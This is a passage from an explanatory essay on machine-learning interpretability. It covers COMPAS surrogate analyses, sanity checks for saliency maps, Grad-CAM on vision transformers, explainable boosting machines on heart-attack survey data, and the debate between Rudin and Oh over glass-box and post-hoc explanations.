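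Missing inputs are a problem for every surrogate of COMPAS, however flexible. If the score adds points for unemployment and young people are more often unemployed, a surrogate whose only input is age will attribute those points to age. Rudin and colleagues criticize other models of COMPAS for this, including one by Tan and colleagues that allowed for nonlinear effects. Rudin and colleagues' own method avoids the problem if its assumptions hold, but they acknowledge that only the developer could verify them.

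### What agreement between a surrogate and a score establishes

A surrogate that agrees closely with a black box on a large, representative sample can predict the black box's outputs for similar people. This is enough to forecast how many defendants a county's tool will rate high-risk next year. The close agreement also shows that the black box doesn't use a formula that would have given the people in the sample very different scores.

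A surrogate can agree closely with a black box without using the same features. In the age example, a regression that adds a point for group B agrees perfectly with a score that ignores group. Likewise, an accurate surrogate that omits race does not prove that the score ignores race or features that stand in for it. To show this uncertainty, a study by Fisher, Rudin and Dominici, which Rudin and colleagues mention, considers all the models of a given kind that approximate COMPAS well and finds the ones that depend most and least on race. If even the least dependent model relied heavily on race, that would be much better evidence that COMPAS does too, though only among the kinds of model considered.

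One strong feature can also account for most of a surrogate's overall agreement with a model. Rudin and colleagues predicted the general score much better before subtracting the effect of age than after. A surrogate of the full score could agree well with it for the same reason and still be badly wrong about criminal history or race. ProPublica's regression table reports an Akaike information criterion, which helps to compare models fitted to the same data but doesn't measure agreement. The table doesn't show how many scores the regression reproduces.

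### The developer's reply

Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020), in *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring*, quote and answer a reply by Eugenie Jackson and Christina Mendoza of Northpointe. Jackson and Mendoza called the guide's formula a "clearly informal description" and said that transformations of variables were beyond the guide's scope. Rudin and colleagues reasonably took this to mean that the formula may well transform age non-linearly, as they had conjectured, though the quoted passage does not confirm any particular transformation. They also asked how a practitioner or reporter could have known that a printed equation was informal.

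Northpointe also pointed out that COMPAS counts arrests, whereas Rudin and colleagues' first analysis counted charges. When they switched to arrests, the general score showed a somewhat clearer relationship with criminal history, so the weak dependence they first reported may have come partly from counting charges. Northpointe also objected to descriptions of COMPAS as a model with 137 inputs. In its *Official Response to Science Advances*, which answers a different paper, equivant states that most of the 137 questionnaire items assess a person's needs and do not affect the risk score. Rudin and colleagues accept that the violent score uses at most 26.

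Jackson and Mendoza added that every agency using the tool has full access to its variables and scoring. If so, an agency could settle the question about age by scoring the same answers with different ages entered. Defendants do not have this access. In *Loomis v. Wisconsin*, a 2016 case that Rudin and colleagues discuss, the court required reports containing COMPAS scores to include a warning to judges that the company treats its method as proprietary.

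Secrecy also makes it hard to tell an unusual formula from a mistake. Rudin and colleagues found a man with 22 arrests and 40 charges, including robbery with a deadly weapon, who had the lowest possible violent score. They argue that the guide's formula should not produce this score unless someone entered his record incorrectly or left part of it out. But they could not rule out that the real formula contains something the guide omits. Similarly, Glenn Rodríguez, whom a parole board refused to release, found an error on his COMPAS form but couldn't show that it had changed his score.

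### Error rates need no surrogate

ProPublica's best-known finding does not depend on the regression. For 7,214 defendants, ProPublica counted how often a higher score went to someone who did not reoffend within two years, and how often a low score went to someone who did.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Higher score, among those who did not reoffend | 805 of 1,795 (45%) | 349 of 1,488 (23%) |
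| Low score, among those who reoffended | 532 of 1,901 (28%) | 461 of 966 (48%) |
| Reoffended, among those with a higher score | 63% | 59% |

These figures use only scores, outcomes and recorded race, so a mistake about the age curve cannot affect them. However, *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (Barenstein, 2019) reports an important error in the data sets that ProPublica built to study reoffending within two years, so the exact percentages should be treated with some caution.

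Researchers also disagree about what the gap means. *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses* (2016), a rejoinder in a journal of the US federal courts, concludes that ProPublica failed to show racial bias in COMPAS. Rudin and colleagues argue that by controlling for age and criminal history, ProPublica implies that a score based only on those two factors would be fair. But such a score, they say, can also have unequal error rates. They tested the rule "predict an arrest if the person is 24 or younger". Its rate of false alarms was about 10 percentage points higher for Black defendants, and its rate of missed reoffenders was about 10 points higher for white defendants.

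The age rule shows that error rates can differ by race even when a model does not use race. Its gaps are only about half the size of those ProPublica found for COMPAS, though Rudin and colleagues cite a simple model based on age and prior offences whose gaps are just as large. This does not change the counts, and a person can object to Black defendants bearing more of the false alarms, whatever the cause, without knowing the formula. But the claim that COMPAS scores two otherwise identical people differently because of race requires evidence about how the score is calculated, which error rates cannot provide.

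## Image heatmaps from networks with randomised weights

People who explain an image classifier often have the whole network, including every weight and intermediate result, whereas ProPublica had to infer how COMPAS worked from records of its scores. The heatmaps they make from the network are post-hoc, local and model-specific. Even with this access, the maps can still be unfaithful. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) found that some popular methods produce almost the same map after random numbers replace the network's learned weights.

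### Three ways to make a heatmap

An image classifier calculates a score for each class, such as "dog". A *gradient map* shows, for each pixel, how fast the score for one class changes when that pixel changes slightly. A single backward pass, from the score through the layers to the pixels, computes all these rates.

*Guided backpropagation* alters the backward pass. Many networks are built from ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and 0 otherwise. An ordinary backward pass blocks the gradient at units whose input was negative. Guided backpropagation also blocks it wherever the gradient itself is negative, which makes the maps look cleaner. But the results are no longer rates of change. Suppose two pixels, x₁ and x₂, both equal 1 and the score is

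S = 2·ReLU(x₁) − 3·ReLU(x₁ + x₂)

The gradient is −1 for x₁ and −3 for x₂. Guided backpropagation discards the negative gradient at the second unit and gives 2 and 0, so x₁ gets a positive value even though raising it lowers the score. Changing the weight of −3 to −30 would not change the guided map.

*Grad-CAM* ("gradient-weighted class activation mapping") works on a coarser grid. The last convolutional layer of a network outputs many feature maps, small grids that record how strongly a learned pattern appears in each part of the image. Grad-CAM averages the gradient of the class score over each feature map Aₖ to get a weight αₖ, and then calculates

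heatmap = ReLU(Σ αₖAₖ)

Suppose one feature map is 4 in the top left corner and 0 elsewhere, and another is 2 in the bottom right corner and 0 elsewhere. If their weights for "dog" are 1 and −0.5, the weighted sum is 4 in the top left and −1 in the bottom right. The ReLU sets the −1 to 0, so the heatmap highlights only the top left. For a class whose weights had the opposite signs, it would highlight the bottom right. Software then enlarges the heatmap to the size of the image. A variant called Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the enlarged heatmap by the guided backpropagation map to add fine detail.

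LIME and KernelSHAP cannot distinguish between two networks that give the same outputs. These three methods, however, use the weights and activations that produced the prediction. For a linear model, the gradient is the list of weights, so changing the weights always changes the explanation. Adebayo and colleagues tested whether this also holds for deep networks.

### Random weights and shuffled labels

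In their *model randomisation* test, Adebayo and colleagues compared explanations of the same image from a trained network and from a copy whose weights they had replaced with random numbers. They started at the layer nearest the output and randomised more layers at each step until no trained weights were left. This took 17 steps for Inception v3, a network trained on the ImageNet collection of photographs. They also randomised single layers and left the others unchanged.

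In their *data randomisation* test, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new network until it got more than 95% of the shuffled labels right. This network had memorised its training set and did no better than chance on new images. They compared its heatmaps with those of a network trained on the correct labels. They argue that if an explanation of a CT scan stayed the same even when the training diagnoses were assigned at random, it could not have explained how scans relate to diagnoses.

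They used four measures of similarity between two heatmaps:

- the rank correlation of the pixels' values, including their signs
- the rank correlation of the absolute values, which ignores signs
- the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares matching patches of the two maps
- the correlation between histograms of oriented gradients (HOG), which summarise the directions of the edges in each map

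The tests covered Inception v3 and smaller networks trained on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing.

| Method | After randomising the weights | After training on shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Changed | Changed substantially |
| Grad-CAM | Changed | Changed, with more disconnected patches |
| Guided backpropagation | Barely changed | Changed somewhat, but still highlighted most of the digit |
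| Gradient × input, integrated gradients | Signs changed, but the object stayed visible | Signs changed, but the object stayed visible |

Guided Grad-CAM maps also barely changed when the network's weights were randomised. In one example, guided backpropagation produced virtually indistinguishable maps of a child's skeletal X-ray for a network trained to estimate age from bones and for a copy with completely random weights.

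The methods in the last row multiply the gradient by the pixel's value or, for integrated gradients, by its distance from a baseline. A black pixel has the value 0, so its attribution is 0 whatever the weights are, provided that integrated gradients uses a black baseline. A white digit on a black background therefore remains visible in the map of any network. For these methods, the rank correlation of signed values fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised, but the correlation of absolute values stayed high. If a heatmap shows only absolute values, a reader could easily mistake the random network's map for a real explanation.

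### Maps that resemble an edge detector's

An edge detector marks the places in an image where brightness changes sharply. It uses no trained model, yet Adebayo and colleagues found its output strikingly similar to some saliency maps, especially those from guided backpropagation and its variants. An object's outline is made of edges, so an edge detector also appears to highlight the right thing, and a viewer who already knows the predicted class may take the outline as the reason for the prediction.

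Adebayo and colleagues explain how an untrained network can have this effect by analysing one that applies a small filter across the image, passes the results through ReLU units and adds them up. The example below simplifies the image to a single row of pixels and shows part of that row. Each filter takes a weighted sum of each pixel and its left and right neighbours, using three arbitrary weights.

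| Pixel | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Gradient with filter (−2, 0, 1) | 0 | 0 | −2 | −2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Gradient with filter (1, −3, 1) | 0 | 0 | 1 | −3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Where brightness is uniform, neighbouring units are either all on or all off, so the gradient is constant (zero, for these filters). Near the edge, some units switch on and the gradient changes. Replacing one filter with the other changes the gradient values but not where they appear. Some filters show no edge, such as one with three positive weights, because every unit would be on. Adebayo and colleagues suggest that a similar principle may apply to networks with many layers.

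### Why a map that survives cannot describe what the network learned

Training changes only a network's weights and other parameters, so randomising all of them keeps the architecture but removes everything the network learned. If the trained and randomised networks give the same heatmap for an image, the heatmap must depend on the image, the architecture or the explanation method. A reader couldn't tell from the heatmap alone whether the network recognises birds or guesses.

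Such a map may still highlight the bird, because the bird is often the most detailed thing in the photograph, but it would do so even if the network relied on the background. An edge map would have outlined the animal in the wolf classifier's photographs and hidden the classifier's reliance on snow.

### The outcome depends on the task

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the images in these tests made some methods look worse than they are. A picture of a handwritten digit contains nothing but the digit, so a random network may respond to the digit, as a trained network should. Similar maps from the two networks could then both be correct.

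They designed tasks in which a trained network has to use only part of the image. In one, they added a rectangle, an empty circle or nothing to each picture of a digit. They trained one network to name the digit and another to name the added shape, each to 99% accuracy. In another task, each image combined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one of them determined the label. Guided backpropagation and the gradient both highlighted the relevant object and gave visibly different maps for random networks.

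Yona and Greenfeld judge example maps by eye, a practice that Adebayo and colleagues warn about. But it is fairly easy to see which of two objects a map highlights, so the examples are good evidence that guided backpropagation can depend on what a network has learned. The method is still uninformative about an ordinary photograph when the trained and random networks give the same map for it. Failing the test therefore counts against a method on the task tested but does not show that the method ignores the weights on every task.

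Yona and Greenfeld also found that both methods pass the test on the new tasks, so passing gives no reason to prefer one over the other. They conclude that the test may be too weak to distinguish between the many methods available.

### The similarity measure and the order of randomisation

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, show that SSIM rewards noise. For matching patches A and B of two maps, SSIM includes the factor

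(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

where σ_A² and σ_B² are the variances within the patches, σ_AB is their covariance and C is a small constant. Suppose both variances are 1 and C is 0.01. A covariance of 0.5 gives a factor of about 0.50. If one patch is unrelated noise, the covariance is 0 and the factor is about 0.005. A method that output random noise would therefore appear extremely sensitive to the weights. Adebayo and colleagues' own calibration agrees, since the SSIM between a gradient map and random noise averaged about 0.0003.

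Gradients in deep ReLU networks resemble noise, which may partly explain the gradient method's good result. Grad-CAM produces much smoother maps. For Inception v3, Grad-CAM's SSIM scores were among the highest, close to those of guided backpropagation, even though Adebayo and colleagues count it among the methods that pass.

Binder and colleagues also object to randomising from the output downwards, because this leaves the lower layers intact until late in the test. If those layers do not respond to the surface of a lake, no later layer can use it, and an accurate map will leave the lake blank before and after randomisation. Strong activations also tend to stay influential. If one group of activations is ten times as strong as another group of the same size, and a random layer gives the strong group a positive total, the weak group has about a 3% chance of contributing more, by their theorem.

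Some networks, such as ResNet-34, have *skip connections* that carry signals past a layer unchanged. When Binder and colleagues randomised one late layer of ResNet-34, the class scores stayed highly correlated with the original ones. An accurate explanation should therefore have stayed similar too, rather than changing completely.

They then ranked methods with an erasure test, in which they blurred the regions scored highest in each map and measured how far the prediction fell. Guided backpropagation did substantially better than the gradient, gradient × input and integrated gradients, the opposite of its ranking under randomisation. But blurring removes edges and may favour any method that highlights them, which weakens the support for guided backpropagation. Binder and colleagues acknowledge that other ways of altering the image would give different results.

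They accept that changing a network's behaviour should change its explanation. They conclude that the test can show whether randomisation affects a map at all, but that similarity scores should not be used to rank the methods that pass. Their objections do not undermine the X-ray example, because every layer had been randomised. The maps from the trained and random networks might both be accurate, since random filters respond to edges, but they would then show something the two networks have in common, not what training added.

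*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes the randomisation checks as necessary but not sufficient. A program that used a network's weights only to seed a random-number generator would pass both checks because it would produce different noise for every network, but its maps would be useless.

### Randomisation tests on newer networks

Many current image models are *vision transformers*, which divide an image into patches and use attention to combine information from them. Researchers still apply the randomisation test, but often take Binder and colleagues' objections into account. *Playing the network backward* (2026) leaves out SSIM because of those objections, and *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) treats the test only as a complementary check.

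The choice of measure can still decide the result. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) tests a vision transformer that produces its own heatmap. After full randomisation, this map had a cosine similarity of 0.963 with the original, but the top 10% of patches in the two maps overlapped by only 10.9%, about the overlap expected by chance, and the patches' ranks were negatively correlated. Cosine similarity alone would suggest that the map hardly depended on the weights. This measure is high for any two maps whose values are all positive and vary little. For example, the maps (9, 10, 11) and (11, 10, 9) have a cosine similarity of 0.987, although they rank the patches in opposite orders.

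Passing the randomisation test shows that a model's heatmaps depend on its weights, but the maps could still highlight the wrong regions. Some researchers also infer more than this from a pass. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) reports that randomising a new transformer's weights greatly changed its maps, and takes this to suggest that the highlighted regions are "indeed what the model sees".

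### Grad-CAM on eight current networks

In *Does Explainability Transfer?*, Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026) tested, without randomising weights, whether a method that works on one kind of network also works on another. They applied 13 methods to one convolutional network and seven transformers or hybrids, using the same 1,000 photographs. They checked whether the brightest point of each heatmap fell inside a box around the object. For gradient and Grad-CAM methods, they also measured how much of the heatmap lay on the object itself.

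| Network explained with Grad-CAM | Brightest point inside the box | Share of the heatmap on the object |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (convolutional) | 98% | 58% |
| ViT-B/16 (an early transformer design) | 93% | 56% |
| Swin-B (attention within small windows) | 100% | 51% |
| EfficientViT-B2 (a cheaper form of attention) | 55% | 27% |
| Random point or map | 61% | 18% |

The boxes are large and usually central, so even a random point falls inside most of them. By the stricter measure, no method put more than 60% of its heatmap on the object for any network. On EfficientViT-B2, Grad-CAM did worse than a random point. Nishankar and colleagues attribute this to the network's attention, which lets every position draw on the whole image and leaves the final feature maps flatter. They also ranked the methods on each network by the box measure. The average correlation between two networks' rankings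 was 0.35, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relationship.

Methods that rely on a network's internals are harder to apply to other networks. Nishankar and colleagues studied seven transformers and hybrids, but could apply two methods that directly use attention to only one of them. Even Grad-CAM needed a different layer in ViT-B/16, because that network's final scores depend on a single summary position, so the patches in the last layer receive no gradient.

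Measures of location cannot establish faithfulness. An accurate heatmap of the wolf classifier, for example, would be brightest on the snow and count as a miss. Measures meant to test faithfulness directly also have problems. One of them, *faithfulness correlation*, compares the attributions with the change in output when groups of pixels change. Nishankar and colleagues found that it barely distinguished between methods. *HiLRP* (2026), which compares 14 methods on 10 architectures, found the measure indistinguishable from noise wherever it could be calculated. *HiLRP* also reports that no earlier method was reliable on every family of vision transformer.

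Larger networks do not solve the problem. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (Cedro and Chlebus, 2026) selected as many of each heatmap's highest-scoring pixels as the object covers, then measured the share that lay on the object. In photographs of pets, Grad-CAM scored 46% for a pretrained ResNet-50 with 23.5 million parameters and 32% for a pretrained transformer with 303 million. Both networks classified the pets almost perfectly. The pets covered about 30% of the image on average, so the transformer's heatmaps were hardly better than a random ranking of pixels. Pretraining made explanations depend more on the learned weights but did not consistently improve these scores.

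### Following the output instead of the computation

A heatmap can also depend on the network's answer without showing how the network reached it. Tan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We Merely Justifying Results ex Post Facto?*, call this *explanatory inversion*. To detect it, they train the model first and then add a feature that matches its output, so the model can't have learned the connection. In one example, they put a bright pixel in the corner of every test image from one class. Several of the four methods they tested (LIME, Shapley sampling, integrated gradients and occlusion) then highlighted the corner. They did not test Grad-CAM.

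This is weak evidence of inversion, because a network may respond to a bright pixel even if it never learned to associate it with a class. A map that highlights the pixel could then be correct. Their score for inversion, on which 0 is best and 1 worst, is also hard to interpret. By default it is

√[(R² + (1 − F)²) / 2]

where F measures faithfulness and R is the correlation between changes in the attributions and changes in the output. Suppose a linear model multiplies each feature by a weight, and the explanation reports exactly these products. Changing a feature then changes its attribution and the output by the same amount, so R is 1 and the score is at least 0.71, even though the explanation is correct. Tan and colleagues also contradict themselves about R, stating in one place that a higher value means less inversion.

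Their experiments therefore do not show whether explanations reflect a model's output more than its computation. A more convincing test would need a model whose computation the researchers already knew, so that they could compare each explanation with it.

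## Explainers tested on a heart-attack model whose workings are known

A researcher who knows exactly how a model calculates can compare an explanation with the calculation. Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues (2026) did this in their preprint *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening*. They trained an *explainable boosting machine*, a glass-box model, to recognise which respondents to a US health survey had had a heart attack. They also compared its accuracy with that of nine other models, which bears on an older dispute about whether readable models must be less accurate.

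### A sum of curves

A linear regression gives each feature one weight, so the feature's effect is a straight line. A generalized additive model replaces each line with a curve:

g(E[y]) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ)

Here E[y] is the expected outcome, β₀ is a constant and fⱼ is the curve for feature j. The function g converts E[y] to a suitable scale, usually log odds for a yes-or-no outcome.

*InterpretML* (Nori, Jenkins and colleagues, 2019) introduced the explainable boosting machine, which builds these curves from many small decision trees. Each tree uses one feature and corrects a little of the remaining error, and training then moves on to the next feature. Because the steps are very small, the order of the features hardly matters. After training, each feature's trees become a lookup table, and the model predicts by adding one number from each table.

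The lender's rule fits this form if the lender approves every applicant with at least 2 points.

| Income | Points | Debt | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 25 | 0 | 5 or less | 1 |
| From 25 to below 40 | 1 | Above 5 | 0 |
| 40 or more | 2 | | |

The applicant with an income of 24 and a debt of 3 gets 0 + 1 = 1 point. The applicant could not work out what to change from those two contributions alone, but the full table shows that an income of 25 would earn the missing point.

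A sum of one-feature curves cannot reproduce the disease model from the SHAP example, which responds only to a fever and a cough together. To capture such interactions, the explainable boosting machine can add terms fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ) for selected pairs of features. According to *Value-oriented policy distillation for interpretable wind farm power control* (2026), an algorithm called FAST picks the most important pairs. A heatmap can display each pair's term.

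Even an exact reading depends partly on convention. *Missing Values and Imputation in Healthcare Data* (2023) notes that adding a constant to one curve and subtracting it from another changes no prediction, so analysts often shift each curve to average zero over the data. Pairwise terms allow more choices. In the disease model, a patient with both symptoms is 60 points above the average. We can assign all 60 to the pair, or 20 to fever, 20 to cough and 20 to the pair, and the model's output stays the same for every patient. SHAP gives each symptom 30, which is the second version with the pair's 20 split equally.

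Adding many pairwise terms makes a model harder to follow. *Estimate Deformation Capacity of Non-Ductile RC Shear Walls using Explainable Boosting Machine* (2023) says that this does not affect explainability but makes the model less "simulatable", meaning that a person would struggle to work through a prediction. The curves may also make no sense to an expert. The wind-farm paper proposes removing or adding terms on expert advice, even if this makes the model somewhat less accurate.

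### Ten models with nearly the same accuracy

Bin Tareaf and colleagues used answers from 442,067 respondents to a 2022 national telephone survey. About 5.7% reported ever having been diagnosed with a heart attack. The researchers measured accuracy by AUROC, the probability that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen person who had a heart attack than to one who did not. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

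With all 39 features, the ten models scored between 0.8905 and 0.8933, close to the 0.89 that earlier studies reported. But two features, a diagnosis of angina or coronary heart disease and a chest CT scan, may result from the same illness or its treatment. Such *leakage* makes a model look better at screening than it is. When Bin Tareaf and colleagues removed both features, every model's score fell by about 0.05.

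| Model | AUROC without the two features |
|---|---|
| TabICL (pretrained network) | 0.8440 |
| CatBoost (boosted trees) | 0.8439 |
| Explainable boosting machine | 0.8430 |
| XGBoost (boosted trees) | 0.8430 |
| Logistic regression | 0.8405 |
| TabPFN v2 (pretrained network) | 0.8395 |

The four models not shown fell within the same range. The glass-box model was within 0.005 of the best, a margin that Bin Tareaf and colleagues had set before the main runs. It scored 88,413 people in 0.1 seconds. TabICL and TabPFN v2, which predict by comparing new rows with example rows, took 1,153.8 and 642.5 seconds on a graphics processor. Both ran with default settings, so tuning would probably narrow the gap.

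These results show that a hospital would lose almost no predictive performance by choosing the glass-box model for this task. They are weaker evidence about other tasks, because logistic regression also came within 0.0035 of the best model. The survey answers evidently contain few complicated patterns that would give a black box an advantage.

Nori and colleagues had earlier compared their model with four others on five data sets. Their model had the highest AUROC, or tied for it, on four data sets. On the fifth, credit-card fraud, it scored 0.975 against XGBoost's 0.981. All the models ran with default settings, which can put some at a disadvantage. LightGBM, normally a strong method, scored only 0.685 on the fraud data.

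Being able to read the heart-attack model also helped address a difference between the sexes that its overall accuracy did not show. At a single threshold, the model detected 89.0% of men's past heart attacks but only 75.4% of women's. Bin Tareaf and colleagues deleted the curve for sex and every pairwise term that involved sex, which reduced the gap from 12.8 to 4.3 percentage points, averaged over five splits of the data. They conclude that features correlated with sex account for most of the disparity, but by their own figures, deleting the sex terms removed about two-thirds of it. Adding a separate constant for each sex reduced the gap to 1.0 point. Separate thresholds for men and women worked about as well, and also worked for XGBoost, so closing the gap did not require an interpretable model.

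The curves describe who reports a past heart attack, not who will have one. For example, someone who quit smoking after a heart attack appears in the data as a former smoker, and the survey cannot include anyone whose heart attack was fatal.

### How closely the explainers matched the model's own ranking

Because the explainable boosting machine's terms are known, Bin Tareaf and colleagues could calculate how important each feature was to the model overall. They then ranked the features using KernelSHAP and LIME and compared the rankings with Kendall's τ:

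τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

Suppose the true order is A, B, C, D and an explainer gives A, C, B, D. Five of the six pairs are in the same order in both rankings and one is reversed, so τ = (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67. Identical rankings give 1, and random ones give 0 on average.

| Explainer | Model explained | τ | Pairs in the same order, if there are no ties |
|---|---|---|---|
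| KernelSHAP, 25 samples | Explainable boosting machine | 0.724 | 86.2% |
| KernelSHAP, 500 samples | Explainable boosting machine | 0.870 | 93.5% |
| LIME, at best | Explainable boosting machine | about 0.626 | 81.3% |
| TreeSHAP, up to 10,000 samples | XGBoost | 0.884 | 94.2% |

LIME's ranking eventually stopped improving as it used more samples. Its top ten features had a Jaccard overlap of 0.45 with the true top ten, where the overlap is the number of features on both lists divided by the number on at least one. LIME therefore found about six of the ten, since six shared features would give an overlap of 6/14 = 0.43. Bin Tareaf and colleagues describe this as misidentifying "roughly half".

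LIME and KernelSHAP explain single predictions, so a global ranking requires pooling many explanations. "Samples" here seems to mean the people whose explanations were pooled, since TreeSHAP doesn't sample perturbations. If so, part of KernelSHAP's improvement from 25 to 500 samples comes from averaging over more people, because an average over 25 people would be a noisy estimate of the average over everyone even if each explanation were perfect. Pooling the model's own exact contributions for the same 25 people would have shown how much of the error came from averaging over so few.

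The TreeSHAP result is harder to interpret because it compares an explanation of XGBoost with the feature importances of the glass-box model. The two models' predictions were highly correlated, but XGBoost may still rely on the features to different degrees. A τ below 1 could reflect this difference, an error by TreeSHAP, or both.

### Several exact rankings of one model

"The model's exact global importances" sounds like a single list, but there are several reasonable ways to calculate it. Suppose an additive model adds 3 to the log odds for a rare illness that 2% of people have, and 0.4 for a habit that half of them have. After centring, the importances are:

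| Measure of importance | Rare illness | Common habit |
|---|---|---|
| Average absolute contribution | 0.12 | 0.20 |
| Standard deviation of the contribution | 0.42 | 0.20 |
| Highest contribution minus lowest | 3.0 | 0.4 |

The habit ranks first on the first measure and the illness on the other two, although all six numbers are exact.

The marginal SHAP values for this model's log odds are its centred contributions, so pooling their absolute values gives the first row. For a yes-or-no feature, LIME's usual coefficient compares having the person's value with not having it. With enough perturbations on the log-odds scale, that difference is 3 for the illness and 0.4 for the habit, whichever person is being explained. Pooled LIME coefficients would therefore rank the illness first, and explaining more people would never bring them closer to the first row. This may partly explain why LIME did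 not improve in the survey experiment. To that extent, the failure would mean that LIME estimates the chosen importance poorly, not that it describes the model falsely.

Bin Tareaf and colleagues do not say how they pooled the explanations or how they counted pairwise terms. How they counted pairwise terms affects KernelSHAP too, because KernelSHAP splits each pair's contribution between the two features, while the glass-box model can list the pair separately.

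The test covers one model on one data set, and an additive model is an easy case for SHAP, so a good score would not show that KernelSHAP is equally accurate for a deep network with many interactions. LIME's low score is still a good reason not to substitute pooled LIME coefficients for a glass-box model's own importances, which anyone with the model can calculate directly.

### Rudin's case for glass-box models

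In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2019), Rudin argues that courts, hospitals and lenders should use interpretable models instead of explaining black boxes afterwards. The survey results support part of her argument.

Rudin calls the widely assumed trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth for structured data with meaningful features, such as age or number of past arrests. She criticises a widely used diagram from DARPA, the US defence research agency, for showing accuracy falling as explainability rises without any data behind it. In her work on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the accuracy of different algorithms varied by at most 1% on a fixed data set. Interpreting the results helped her team correct the data and improve accuracy by much more.

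Her main example is a model of rearrest in Broward County, the source of ProPublica's COMPAS data. It predicts an arrest within two years if the person

- is a man aged 18 to 20,
- is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, or
- has more than three prior offences.

Otherwise it predicts no arrest. Rudin reports that this model is about as accurate as COMPAS. An algorithm called CORELS found the rules by minimising the error rate plus a penalty λ for each rule. With λ = 0.01, it would add a rule only if that reduced the error rate by at least one percentage point. Finding the best list is computationally hard, but CORELS did it for these data in under a minute.

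Rudin also argues that post-hoc explanations "must be wrong", since a completely faithful one would equal the original model, making it unnecessary. This is convincing for global surrogates, the kind of explanation she defines. If a surrogate agrees with the model for 90% of people, it misdescribes the model's decision for the other 10%, who may not know it. But a narrower statement can be exactly true without reproducing the model. "You would have been approved with an income of 25" is completely faithful to the lender's rule, though it gives little information about other applicants.

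Complicated models also give people more chances to make mistakes. Rudin calculates that if 1% of the answers on COMPAS questionnaires contain typing errors, more than half of the questionnaires have at least one. The calculation uses all of the 130 or more items, but at most 26 of them count towards the violent score. Errors in those items would affect at most about 23% of people at the same error rate. That is still a lot of defendants, and a shorter form would reduce the number further.

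She acknowledges that interpretable models can take more computing, expertise and time to build, and that interpretability is much harder to define for images. Companies also profit from keeping models secret. She therefore suggests two rules for high-stakes decisions. The stronger would ban a black box whenever an equally accurate interpretable model exists. The weaker would require anyone who introduces a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. The heart-attack survey's table of AUROCs is the kind of evidence the weaker rule would produce. A hospital could see from it that the more complicated models gained at most 0.001.

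### A defence of post-hoc methods in science

Oh (2024), in *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability*, replies that scientists often learn from descriptions they know to be simplified. An interpretable model itself simplifies the world, so if its inaccuracy is acceptable, a post-hoc explanation's inaccuracy about a model could be too. Oh calls this "bounded factivity", meaning truth within stated limits. Researchers can use the explanation to form a hypothesis and then test that hypothesis without the model, so the explanation does not have to justify a conclusion by itself.

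Oh's example is a study of type 2 diabetes by Klein and colleagues, who trained networks on images of pancreas tissue and used post-hoc methods to see which structures influenced the predictions. The explanations highlighted fat cells near the islets, the clusters of cells that produce insulin. The researchers then measured the distances and found that islets were significantly closer to fat cells in people with diabetes, after adjusting for age, sex and body mass index. These measurements would still be valid even if the heatmaps were somewhat unfaithful.

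A refused borrower or a defendant is asking what the model did, so they have no comparable measurement to rely on instead. If the explanation is unfaithful, they get a wrong answer, and nothing outside the model can correct it. Oh's comparison of the two kinds of simplification also omits the errors that a post-hoc explanation adds to the model's own, which are the only errors a glass-box model has.

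Rudin and Oh disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Rudin is concerned with high-stakes decisions, while Oh limits the defence to scientific discovery with accessible models and sets ethical questions aside. Oh also acknowledges relying on a single case study and not saying how to measure whether an explanation is accurate enough. Rudin accepts that a post-hoc explanation can expose some faults. She describes a network that relied on the word "portable" printed on X-rays and says an explanation of the model would have revealed this.

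### Models that agree on the decision but not on the reasons

A glass-box model makes the explanation faithful, but the explanation might be different for another equally good model. In *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, Thackshanaramana (2026) trained four tree-based models and a logistic regression on each of 24 data sets, then compared the SHAP rankings of each pair of models on test cases that all five put in the same class. This gave 93,510 comparisons.

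In 35.4% of them, the rank correlation was below 0.5. The correlation averaged 0.676 between two tree-based models but only 0.415 between a tree-based model and the logistic regression. For 200 people in census data whom XGBoost and logistic regression classified identically, the two models' top three features differed 99.5% of the time. XGBoost's usually included marital status and occupation, while the logistic regression's included sex and age. An auditor looking for sex discrimination could therefore reach a different conclusion depending on which model the company had chosen.

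The study counted two models' predictions as matching if they gave the same class. One model can give a person a probability of 0.51 and another 0.99, and different attributions are then to be expected. The study also used TreeSHAP for the trees and KernelSHAP for the logistic regression, so the explainer differed as well as the kind of model. When LIME explained both kinds on five of the data sets, the difference in average correlation was 0.078 instead of 0.261. Thackshanaramana attributes this to LIME's use of linear surrogates, but using the same explainer for both kinds may have contributed.

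A further experiment was meant to rule out chance differences in training. Two XGBoost models with different random seeds had a correlation of exactly 1.000 on all 20 data sets, compared with 0.369 between XGBoost and logistic regression. The perfect correlation suggests that changing the seed produced the same model, so the result is weak evidence of how much retraining can alter an explanation.

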